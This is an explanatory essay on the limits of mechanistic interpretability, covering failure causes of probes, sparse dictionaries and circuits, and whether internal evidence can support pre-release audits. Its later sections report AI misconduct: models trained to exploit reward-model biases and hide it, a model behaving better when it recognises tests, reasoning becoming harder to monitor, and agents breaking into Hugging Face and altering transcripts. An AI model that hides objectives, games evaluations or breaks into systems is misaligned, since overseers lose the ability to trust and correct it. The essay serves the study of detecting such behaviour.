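In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 significant results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows the same error with an untrained BERT and 300 film reviews. Without a correction, some components of the model's activations correlate significantly with whether a review is positive.

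The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A network can answer many questions about itself, such as what its output would be if someone removed a certain head. An explanation gives its own answers, and its error is

error = average over questions of D(network's answer, explanation's answer)

where D measures how much two answers differ. Researchers should state which questions they are asking, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure D. A faithfulness score for a circuit already makes these choices, but usually without saying so. Someone who tests only the removal of everything outside the circuit, for example, has no evidence about what happens when part of the circuit itself is removed.

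Estimates also need error bars and comparisons with rival hypotheses. Researchers can get error bars by repeating an analysis with other seeds, prompts or settings. They can test whether a result depends on training by running the same analysis on a network with random weights, or randomise a single block to test whether it depends on what that block learned. Shuffling the labels tests whether the method would find a pattern in anything. These controls can take little compute. If a trained network scores higher than each of 20 random versions, the chance of that happening under the rival hypothesis is at most 1 in 21, just under 5%.

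An explanation that beats a random network can still be wrong, because the comparison only shows that training made a difference. An SAE latent that misses some instances of its feature because of absorption could easily pass such a test. Error bars don't help when several explanations fit equally well, as with the two circuits that can each tell whether two inputs differ. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. Allowing fewer kinds of explanation can help narrow them down, as can the richer questions mentioned earlier. The framework doesn't determine which questions matter, so a researcher can still choose ones that favour a preferred explanation, although readers can see the choice.

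The paper excludes exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and studies of what people understand from an explanation. It also excludes systems that researchers can't describe as a causal model with a fixed distribution of inputs. This last exclusion could matter for AI agents, because an agent's actions affect what it reads next.

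## Do the failures sort into a few causes?

Absorption, self-repair and dark matter describe symptoms more than causes. A good classification by cause should cover the known failures, include only causes that tests can tell apart, and let a researcher predict which method will fail on which network. "Reconstruction error" is a poor category by this standard. A dictionary can leave part of an activation in its residual because the dictionary is too small, its training data lacked relevant examples, or the activation has dense structure, and each cause needs a different fix.

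### Classifications that already exist

The most detailed classification of these failures covers only sparse dictionaries. Shi and colleagues identify five assumptions behind dictionary learning and what goes wrong when each is false.

| Assumption | What happens when it is false | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Features are linear directions | There is no direction to find | The curved features they review don't establish it, because each lies in a flat subspace |
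| Each feature has one dimension | Several latents cover the feature in pieces | Calendar circles and character counts |
| Few features are active at once | Dense structure stays in the residual | Residuals fit this, but nobody has isolated the dense part |
| Each feature belongs to one layer | The dictionary describes one layer's share of it | Crosscoder latents that span layers fit this but don't prove it |
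| Only one dictionary fits | Latents split, absorb, merge, or change with the seed | Proofs, synthetic data and trained models |

One prediction from this scheme is that a dictionary should use several latents to cover a feature that fills a plane. Superposition isn't on the list because dictionaries are designed to handle it by having more directions than the activation has dimensions. Attention routing isn't on the list either, though Shi and colleagues mention it elsewhere as a limit of methods that replace part of the network.

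*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sorts the field's problems into methods, applications, and social and policy questions. Under methods, it lists limits of sparse dictionaries. These include both causes of lost precision, such as features spread over several heads or layers, and practical problems, such as the compute needed to train dictionaries for large models. The grouping suits a research agenda, but it wasn't designed for diagnosing a particular failure.

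*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a scheme that applies to any method. It distinguishes four problems:

- estimation error, where results vary with the seed or the sample
- misspecification, where even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly
- non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well
- a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim

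The scheme is useful for suggesting remedies, such as the targeted interventions recommended earlier for networks with several sufficient pathways. But its categories don't refer to anything in the network. For example, a linear probe that can't decode an onion representation and a graph that holds attention fixed are both misspecified, but they need unrelated fixes.

Another kind of account attributes the failures to human categories. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that features and circuits compress a model into objects people can read, and that the abstractions often come from the person explaining. They contrast a chatbot with a clinic's scoring rule, in which a raised blood marker always adds one point. Staff can work out what would change the rule's decision, but the chatbot gives only plausible reasons. They accept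 that features and circuits can help with analysis and debugging. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't provide a way to tell a category supplied by the explainer from one the model uses, though experiments on Othello models have done this in one case.

None of these works combines superposition, nonlinear features, distributed computation and attention routing into one scheme, so the four-cause scheme is a proposal. It also needs additions.

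### What the four causes leave out

All four causes are facts about a network that cause problems only when a method assumes they are false. For example, content-dependent attention isn't a problem for an experiment that recomputes the attention pattern. At least three other causes lie in the method, its data or the evaluation.

One cause is the training objective. It may have many equally good solutions, or its best solution may be wrong, as when feature absorption lowers the sparsity penalty.

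Unrepresentative data is another cause. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. Data may also explain why, on the task about Mary and John, SAEs trained on task prompts beat SAEs trained on general text in every test that Shi and colleagues review, although the task-specific SAEs also had more tuning.

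Finally, the test may be faulty. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probes with a floor, the score a classifier reaches from a simple description of the input without using the network. In earlier work, probes on Llama-2-70B predicted the locations of places in New York City with an R² of 0.36. Garg's classifier reached 0.33 from the spelling of the places' names, so the probe's score is hardly evidence that the model has a map of the city. For places around the world, the floor was 0.61 and the probe reached 0.91, a gap that spelling doesn't explain.

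The table gives one documented failure for each combination of cause and method. A dash means that no clear case is available.

| Cause | Probes | Sparse dictionaries | Circuits and graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Worked example only: a linear readout explains half the variance of two features in one dimension | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso: a stronger encoder used interference to reconstruct better without learning the features | Anthropic's researchers: many weights connected latents that were never active together |
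| Nonlinear features | Csordás and colleagues: no usable linear subspace for each position in the smallest networks | Bhalla and colleagues: separate latents for a year's last digit and its decade | Gurnee and colleagues: one character count became many interacting latents |
| Distributed computation | – | Lindsey and colleagues: features persisted across layers, so one-layer dictionaries can learn them repeatedly | McGrath and colleagues: later layers restored about 70% of a lost logit |
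| Attention routing | – | He and colleagues: a sparse replacement for attention still needed full-size queries and keys | Kamath and colleagues: the older graph didn't show why the model chose "B" |
| Objective | Hewitt and Liang: a large probe learned random labels with 92.8% accuracy | Cho and colleagues: 11% of latents matched between seeds on Llama 3.1 8B | Sutter and colleagues: flexible maps found perfect matches in untrained models |
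| Data | Wang and colleagues: 99.4% on familiar data, 0.5% on HarmBench | Kissane and colleagues: no good latents for refusal | Ameisen and colleagues: almost all error nodes on scrambled text |
| Test | Garg: spelling nearly matched a probe for places in New York | Korznikov and colleagues: 0.87 for constrained directions, 0.90 for ordinary ones | Makelov and colleagues: patching one direction had an effect, patching the whole MLP didn't |

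Probes have blank cells for distributed computation and attention because a probe isn't meant to explain how information reached an activation, so it can't get that explanation wrong. The blanks don't mean that probes handle either one well.

Attention routing is probably the cause that best predicts failures. If the answer depends on which token a head reads from, a graph with frozen attention will miss the reason, and we can know this before drawing the graph. Superposition predicts dictionary failures much less well. On Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, one SAE design recovered almost all the directions and another recovered almost none, with the same superposition.

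### A diagnosis with a known answer

Board games make diagnosis easier because the rules and the list of moves together determine the board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 SAEs on a chess model and over 500 on an Othello model. In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Both models are eight-layer transformers with a 512-dimensional residual stream, trained only on lists of moves.

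The SAEs and probes are applied to the residual stream after the sixth layer. Chess has 768 properties to find, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each square. Coverage is the average F1 score of the latents that best detect each property. Board reconstruction is less strict. It counts a property as present whenever any latent that is at least 95% precise for that property is active.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
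|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAEs, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The best chess SAEs reach only 0.48 on coverage, and the probe results rule out several explanations. Linear probes recover the board almost perfectly from the same vector, so the network represents it there in a linearly readable form, and the low coverage isn't due to the information being spread over other layers. The probes aren't computing the board themselves, because they reach only 0.26 on an untrained network. Attention routing isn't relevant, since neither score measures how the information got there.

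The controls rule out some faults in the test. The SAEs' reconstruction scores are near zero on untrained networks, so the trained network's 0.85 depends on what it learned. The chess scores in the table also exclude pieces on their starting squares, which inflated the score of the SAE at the first layer. Excluding them lowered the probes' score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

Superposition is harder to rule out, because labels can help a probe find a readout despite interference, while SAEs are trained without labels. Othello's 128 properties (two colours on each of 64 squares) could all have perpendicular directions in 512 dimensions, but the 768 chess properties could not. If lack of room were the main problem, coverage should be much better for Othello, but it is 0.52, compared with 0.48 for chess. This is weak evidence against superposition as the main cause, because the games differ in other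 ways and both networks presumably represent more than the board.

The training objective is the most likely remaining cause. Karvonen and colleagues found many latents that detect combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, with recall R, the share of cases it catches:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

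Suppose four latents fire only when the pawn is present, each in a different quarter of the positions where it appears. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Coverage counts only the best latent, so it is 0.4, while reconstruction combines all four and is 1. This kind of splitting explains how a dictionary can capture most of the board without having a single latent for each piece.

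It doesn't explain the gap between 0.85 and the probes' 0.98. Either the SAEs leave some information about the board in the residual, or their latents encode it in a form that the reconstruction rule misses. Training one probe on the SAEs' reconstructions and another on their residuals would show which.

For chess strategy, by contrast, the network itself may be part of the problem. On forks, where one piece attacks two others, a linear probe scores only 0.68 and the best SAE reaches 0.38 on coverage. High probe scores can also mislead, since probes for castling rights reach 0.89 even on an untrained network. Those rights correlate with the move number and with how players write down castling.

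### When the labels are wrong

A feature in a network trained on Othello also looked nonlinear because of how researchers labelled it. In 2022, Li and colleagues labelled each square as black, white or empty, and nonlinear probes did much better than linear ones. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then worked very well.

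The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t gives the right colour in all four cases, so even a network with a perfect linear direction for m can appear to lack a linear representation of the disc when the labels record colour.

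Garg repeated the comparison with a floor computed from which squares each player had played on, ignoring all flips.

| Labels | Floor without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 81% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

With the colour labels, the linear probe does worse than a classifier that ignores the game's central rule, but with the other labels it recovers 92% of the possible improvement over the floor. This supports Pafla and colleagues' point that researchers bring their own categories, but it also shows that an experiment can correct those categories.

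The right labels still don't settle how the network organises the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, compared two descriptions. One has 192 separate directions, three for each square. The other has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It converts the activation linearly into a matrix B and computes

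score = rᵀBf

Both descriptions are about 99% accurate, but the shared version needs only 58% as many parameters. Using either one to flip or remove discs in the network's internal board changed the model's legal moves to match the new board, with almost no errors. The edits show that the board representation affects the model's moves, but they don't show which description is correct.

The learned square vectors reflect the layout of the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. That figure fell to 24% when Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, so part of the pattern comes from the probe's form and the game's statistics. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network uses shared parts. A stronger test would leave one combination of square and label out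 of training, then check whether the shared vectors predict a direction that works for editing that combination.

Being able to decode the board from a model doesn't prove that the model has learned the rules, either. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite a study by Vafa and colleagues of an Othello model trained on championship games. The model could accept a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. Cao and colleagues conclude that near-perfect board decoding can coexist with memorised patterns.

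In the model trained on random legal games, linear probes accurately separate legal from illegal moves. A detector without labels, which looks for a change in how far the activation moves from one turn to the next, reached an AUROC of only about 0.68. Since the probes can read the information from the activations, the detector is a more likely cause of the low score than missing information. Using SAE latents raised the AUROC to about 0.75, but this was the best result from eight SAE designs.

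### Telling the causes apart

Outside board games, one symptom often fits several causes. Sharkey and colleagues discuss why a dictionary might have no latent for a useful concept. The model may not represent the concept the way people do, the training data may be too narrow, or the dictionary may be too small. Retraining a dictionary of the same size on richer data would test whether the data was too narrow, and training a larger dictionary on the same data would test whether size was the problem. If neither produces the latent, but a well-controlled probe finds the concept and editing it changes the model's behaviour, the dictionary's training objective becomes the most likely cause.

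A falling probe score can also mislead, because the new data may contain less information. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task where the best possible score is known. When the data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a worse representation. But the ceiling, the most that anyone could predict from the full input, fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The useful quantity is

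share recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

This was 78% before the change and 82% after it, so the data had lost information and the representation stayed about as good.

An intervention could separate each pair of the four causes that concern the network. For each pair, the table gives a symptom that both causes can produce and a test on which they should give different results.

| Pair | Shared symptom | Intervention | Expected results |
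|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition or nonlinear feature | Latents for neighbouring values have similar directions | Move the activation gradually from one value to the next | Superposition: the output jumps. Curved feature: it passes through values in between |
| Superposition or distributed computation | Removing any one neuron changes little | Patch the layer's whole activation | Superposition: the behaviour changes. Distributed over layers: it survives |
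| Superposition or attention routing | A feature's effect doesn't match its connections in the graph | Change the feature with attention frozen, then recomputed | Superposition: a mismatch both times. Routing: only when recomputed |
| Nonlinear feature or distributed computation | Deleting a probe's direction changes nothing | Replace the whole activation with one from another input | Nonlinear: the behaviour changes. Distributed: it survives |
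| Nonlinear feature or attention routing | Steering works for small changes but not large ones | Repeat it with attention frozen | Nonlinear: large changes still fail. Routing: they now work |
| Distributed computation or attention routing | Removing a head changes nothing | Remove it with the other heads' attention frozen | Copies elsewhere: still no change. Other heads redirecting attention: the behaviour breaks |

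Researchers have already run versions of some of these tests. Gupta and colleagues found stepped changes on the circle of weekdays, which are consistent with separate features like those in the circle that Prieto and colleagues built. When Kamath and colleagues froze attention, the results suggested that backup heads had been compensating by redirecting their attention.

The expected results assume that only one of the two causes is present. If a feature is curved and also has a backup in another layer, replacing the whole activation changes nothing, so a researcher would find the backup but miss the curve. Finding the curve would take a second experiment with the backup held fixed. Mixed cases may be common in large models, since the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku involves both a curved feature and several attention heads.

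## Can a map of these causes show, before release, what is not understood about a model?

A map of what people don't understand about a model could list kinds of input and behaviour and mark those that current methods explain poorly. Researchers could base the marks on measurements they already make, such as the share of an attribution graph's influence that runs through error nodes, or a probe's score on a new kind of text. They could then use the table of causes in the previous section to find likely reasons why an explanation is weak and ideas for what to try instead.

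The marks are useful before release only if they predict later surprises. Suppose a developer divides a model's uses into 100 kinds and marks 20 as poorly explained. After release, the model does something unexpected in 10 of the 100 kinds. If the marks were unrelated to the surprises, about 2 of those 10 would be marked. If 8 are marked, surprises occurred in 40% of the marked kinds and 2.5% of the rest. The marks would also have to predict surprises better than simpler methods do, since marking the uses that are rarest in the training data might work just as well. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a large language model, so the evidence comes from narrower experiments.

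### Why a clean result proves little

One good example is enough to show that a model has a problem, and investigators can often confirm it by other means, such as finding the training data responsible. To rule a problem out, they have to know that their search would have found it. Interpretability methods rarely provide that assurance, because many of their failures give no visible sign. For example, absorption can make a latent fail to activate on cases it should detect, and looking at its top examples doesn't reveal the missed cases.

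A low average for the unexplained fraction doesn't help much, because rare failures barely change it. Suppose a dictionary leaves 10% of the variance unexplained on ordinary text, but 100% on a kind of input that occurs once in 10,000. The average rises only from 10% to about 10.01%.

Behavioural tests have a similar limit. If a model passes N randomly chosen tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/N. Ruling out a failure that occurs on one input in a million therefore takes about three million tests, and an attacker who searches for the failure may still find it. Looking inside the model could help because a hidden objective might leave traces on ordinary prompts, before anyone finds the input that triggers bad behaviour.

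### Auditing models with planted objectives

Auditing games test this hope by having one group of researchers plant a problem in a model for others to find. In the 2025 game mentioned earlier, the three teams that found the hidden objective had access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it. The result doesn't show how much access to the weights helped and how much access to the data did.

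Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent. It found the objective in 13% of single runs, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model but failed with one whose training text lacked the planted documents, so the SAE may have worked mainly as a tool for finding text that revealed the objective.

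Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the audit with a new tool. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone:

text = V(h)

ĥ = R(text)

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², and the finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance. This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text.

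The descriptions still contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

The audited model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on fictional research about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

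Agents could win without access to any training data, using only an NLA and conversation with the model. In a typical successful run, the agent noticed the chocolate, read the NLA's descriptions, and found that they linked the behaviour to known reward model biases. SAEs trained on the same generic text didn't reliably help, because they had latents for individual biases but not for the idea that connects them. When agents could search the pretraining text that contained the fictional research, searching worked well by itself and NLAs added nothing.

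This is better evidence for internal methods than the original game, but it depends on choices that an auditor of an unknown model might get wrong. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model didn't mention reward models, though they did mention specific biases. The successful ones were trained on a layer just before the midpoint, where earlier work had located the concept. The planted objective also had a name and a written description that the model had read, which a real objective might lack.

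Success rates like Bricken and colleagues' also show how little a clean audit proves. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and an audit finds 42% of these objectives with no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden objective is

0.1 × 0.58 ÷ (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9) = 6%

With a 13% success rate, it is 9%, only slightly lower than before the audit. Both success rates come from agents that knew there was something to find.

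Shone and Dunlap audit a finetuned model by comparing each of its neurons with the same neuron before finetuning. They tested models with three kinds of planted behaviour: backdoors, which change behaviour when a trigger appears; emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations; and traits picked up from seemingly unrelated training data. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and the comparison led to auditing methods that work from the weights. Finetuning largely reuses functions the neurons already had, so descriptions of the original neurons remain useful. The method requires an earlier version of the model that lacks the problem, and a developer may not have one if the behaviour emerged during pretraining.

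Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that training on a narrow topic changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and that these changes reveal the topic. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data largely removed these changes. A method that finds a behaviour planted by narrow training might therefore miss the same behaviour in a model that learned it among millions of other examples.

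### Audits of models before release

Developers now use evidence from inside models they are about to release. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues recount in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and a matching prompt about real use, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate then rose to about 8%.

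The intervention showed that the 0% was misleading, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to release the model. It doesn't establish that the rate in real use would be 8%, because subtracting a direction can have side effects, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* identifies as a core difficulty of such work. The audit also didn't need a detailed account of the model, since one pair of prompts was enough and SAEs did no better.

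Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt, which suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language.

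Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for awareness of being tested that the model didn't express. They ran NLAs on 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 4% of responses counted as aware, which they took as the approximate noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. But on an evaluation about blackmail, the model stated its awareness more often than the NLA detected it. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a long response, and even tokens next to an explicit remark about testing gave no sign of it.

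A developer could use these rates to mark the evaluations whose results it should trust least. These marks would be a modest example of the map, showing where a behavioural test may not carry over to real use, but not what the model would do there.

### Predicting behaviour on inputs nobody has tried

A map also depends on whether internal evidence can predict behaviour on new inputs. In 2025 Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial classification task that several rules could solve. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones, even when ablation indicated that the model didn't rely on those patterns to follow the rule. The patterns were a useful warning sign, although they didn't correctly explain the behaviour.

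In 2025, Huang and colleagues predicted whether language models would answer correctly on tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, internal variables with a known causal role gave better predictions than other internal features. This suggests that it is worth finding out what a model uses to produce its answers, but someone must first work out the mechanism for each task.

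Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, propose a competition on harder problems. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved and have to predict whether the model would also solve altered versions. Mathematicians write each solution as a short program, so the organisers can change the lengths of a triangle's sides, for example, and compute the new answer automatically. If the model fails on most of the altered versions, its original success counts as fragile.

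Two simple methods for predicting fragility serve as baselines on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that used the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time (±10 points). Internal signals therefore carry some information about fragility, but the organisers leave out cases that aren't clear-cut, so accuracy could be lower in practice. Any map based on explanations would have to beat the confidence signal, which is much easier to obtain.

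testingthewaters suggests checking whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A neuron description that predicts "Denver" after a sentence about Colorado would fail this check, because any reader could make the same prediction. A developer could therefore make a network look well understood by testing it mostly on text where the answer is easy to guess from the prompt.

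### How much do researchers still hope to assure?

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The next month Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that interpretability alone would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one of several imperfect safeguards. Nanda later told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there was no clear path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

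The two positions are less different than they sound, because detecting most problems is a weaker aim than ruling out a particular one. But with 2027 less than a month away, the auditing games don't yet show reliable detection even of planted problems.

By December 2025, DeepMind's team had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists obstacles including superposition across layers, self-repair, and the persistent errors of dictionaries. It also describes an obstacle outside the four causes. Models now use long chains of reasoning and repeated tool calls, so explaining a single prediction covers only a small part of what happened. The team now judges methods by how well they perform practical tasks, such as finding a planted goal, instead of by reconstruction error.

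In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception is too narrow an aim. A more tractable task is to investigate a model that has already done something alarming, such as putting a security hole in monitoring code, and find out whether it was confused or acted on purpose.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that under the new standard, methods will survive because they beat simple baselines, whether or not they produce understanding. It also objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an NLA's description, and that its descriptions may include made-up examples of the thoughts people want to monitor. This matters for a map because a tool can be good at finding planted goals without indicating which goals it would miss. Reconstruction error doesn't indicate that either, though,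 and a practical task at least exposes some failures.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long focused on decomposing models into parts it could fully understand. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also has more incidents to investigate, including attacks by AI models on real computer systems.

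Two leading teams have moved away from complete explanations while the need for internal evidence has grown. Cammarata is more hopeful about complete explanations. If neurons are already readable units, researchers can study them directly and have AI agents run the experiments at scale, without first training a dictionary that leaves part of the model's activations unexplained. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

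Others think the outlook has hardly changed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. That number is hard to interpret without a definition of understanding, but it fits ARC's demanding standard, which researchers haven't yet met even for networks with a few hundred parameters. Cammarata and Hilton could both be largely right, because a neuron can have a clear description even when nobody can predict what the whole network will do.

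### The case for worst-case guarantees

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want explanations that come with a limit on how much the omitted details can affect the model's output. Suppose that on every input of a given kind, the parts an explanation covers give the safe answer a lead of at least 4 logits. If researchers could prove that everything else shifts the lead by at most 3, the safe answer would win on all of those inputs. If they could only prove a limit of 5, they would have no guarantee, even if the typical shift were 0.1.

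A claim about rare behaviour needs a result that doesn't depend on which inputs someone tested. Greenspan and colleagues propose to adapt renormalisation, a set of techniques physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale and work out which fine details still affect it. In physics the scale is usually distance or energy, but a language model has no obvious equivalent, and finding one is part of the group's research agenda. The group hopes for guarantees, or at least diagnostics that indicate when it is safe to ignore the details.

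No such guarantee exists for a large language model. Even for the small transformers described earlier, small unexplained terms made tight bounds hard to prove.

### What a map could support today

A developer could already fill in parts of a map from known failures. The table gives some possible entries.

| Kind of input or behaviour | Known weakness | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in scrambled spelling | Error nodes covered almost all of the scrambled words in one attribution graph | Run more behavioural tests on scrambled text |
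| Multiple-choice answers | Graphs with frozen attention don't show why the model chose an option | Trace the queries and keys |
| Harmful requests from a new source | Probes that were over 98% accurate on familiar prompts often failed on new ones | Label examples from the new source and test the probe on them |
| Tasks on live websites | Researchers lacked a suitable baseline for finding a circuit | Use probes and limit what the agent can do |

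A map of these causes is most useful for choosing tools, because knowing why a method fails often suggests a better one. It can also direct testing towards areas where explanations are weak, although nobody has shown that those areas produce more surprises than others. Until someone does, a developer should devote only part of its testing to them.

A developer could also use a map to state the limits of its understanding in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to release. It might report how often its auditors find planted objectives, which kinds of request its probes have never been trained or tested on, and that it can't explain the model's behaviour in long tasks with tools. Reviewers could then ask for other protection in those areas, such as tighter limits on the model's internet access. Unmarked areas wouldn't justify weaker protection, because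 a missing mark may only mean that nobody has looked.

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face shows how much depends on preparation. The evaluator METR relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that METR's 91-page report never mentions interpretability or activations, and that the investigators couldn't run the main model involved. A map made beforehand could have listed long runs by many agents as poorly understood, but it would not have predicted the break-in. If OpenAI had stored some activations or kept the model available, investigators could at least have tested explanations of the agents' actions against evidence other than the agents' own words.
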